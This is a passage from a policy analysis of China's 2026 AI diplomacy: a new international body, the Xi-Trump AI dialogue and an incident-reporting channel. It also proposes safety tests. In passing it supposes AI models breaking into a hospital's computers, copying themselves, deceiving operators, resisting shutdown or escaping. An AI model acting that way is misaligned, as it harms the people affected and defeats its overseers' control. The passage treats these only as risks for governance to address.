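Schaefer saw the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules, and doubted that it would gain traction, since China has abandoned many such bodies before. In its July digital rights report, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) connected the launch to censorship, raising the concern that the political restrictions in Chinese models could influence AI in other countries. It is reasonable to worry that members may import these restrictions along with cheap models, but that isn't evidence that the organisation exists to spread them.

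Of the three readings, growth best explains the new body, if growth includes foreign markets and diplomatic influence. We would learn more from it about loss of control if its members agreed to test models or report accidents to each other.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nearly nine years. He and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, and the agreement became public on 19 May. Both sides wanted "constructive" exchanges but framed the initiative differently (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*).

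US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, in an interview excerpted by the website clawdbytes (2026), that the US and China were working on a protocol for best practices to keep the most advanced models away from "non-state actors", and that China was willing to talk because America was ahead. The People's Daily called AI a new frontier for cooperation in a June commentary that also attacked American controls on chips, investment and cloud computing. Scholars at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) said the summit had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

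Xi went to Washington in late September. Afterwards the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet next by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Lee (2026) noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side had agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called for joint work against misuse and said AI must stay under human control.

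They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

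The White House put only the dialogue and the incident channel in writing. The stronger promises about guardrails and military decisions come from what officials said afterwards. The line about human control was already standard in Chinese diplomacy.

The incident channel is still the step that best fits the loss-of-control reading. If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's computers during a test, officials in Washington might assume that Beijing had ordered an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Beijing has little reason to want such a channel for economic growth or censorship. However, the channel would also be useful after an attack by criminals, and agreeing to it required very little of China.

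### Acts that would be stronger evidence

One such act would be to apply the export draft's thresholds of 10^26 calculations and 2 trillion parameters inside China, and require the developer of any larger model to test whether the model can copy itself, deceive its operators or resist a shutdown. The duty would have to apply before the company used the model internally, and a regulator would need the power to stop the work. The tests would take companies time and money without helping the censors. If a general AI law or its regulations included this duty, the loss-of-control reading would have the kind of support it now lacks.

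Stopping Moonshot from publishing the weights of a successor to Kimi K3 on safety grounds could be as persuasive, since Beijing would be giving up some of its influence over foreign developers. Without a public explanation, it would be hard to tell whether officials had acted for safety or to keep the technology from American rivals, as they did with Manus.

It would also be informative if China used the incident channel, particularly to report an accident at one of its own companies before anyone else had discovered it. A government that talked about human control only to embarrass the United States would have no reason to reveal that one of its own models had escaped.
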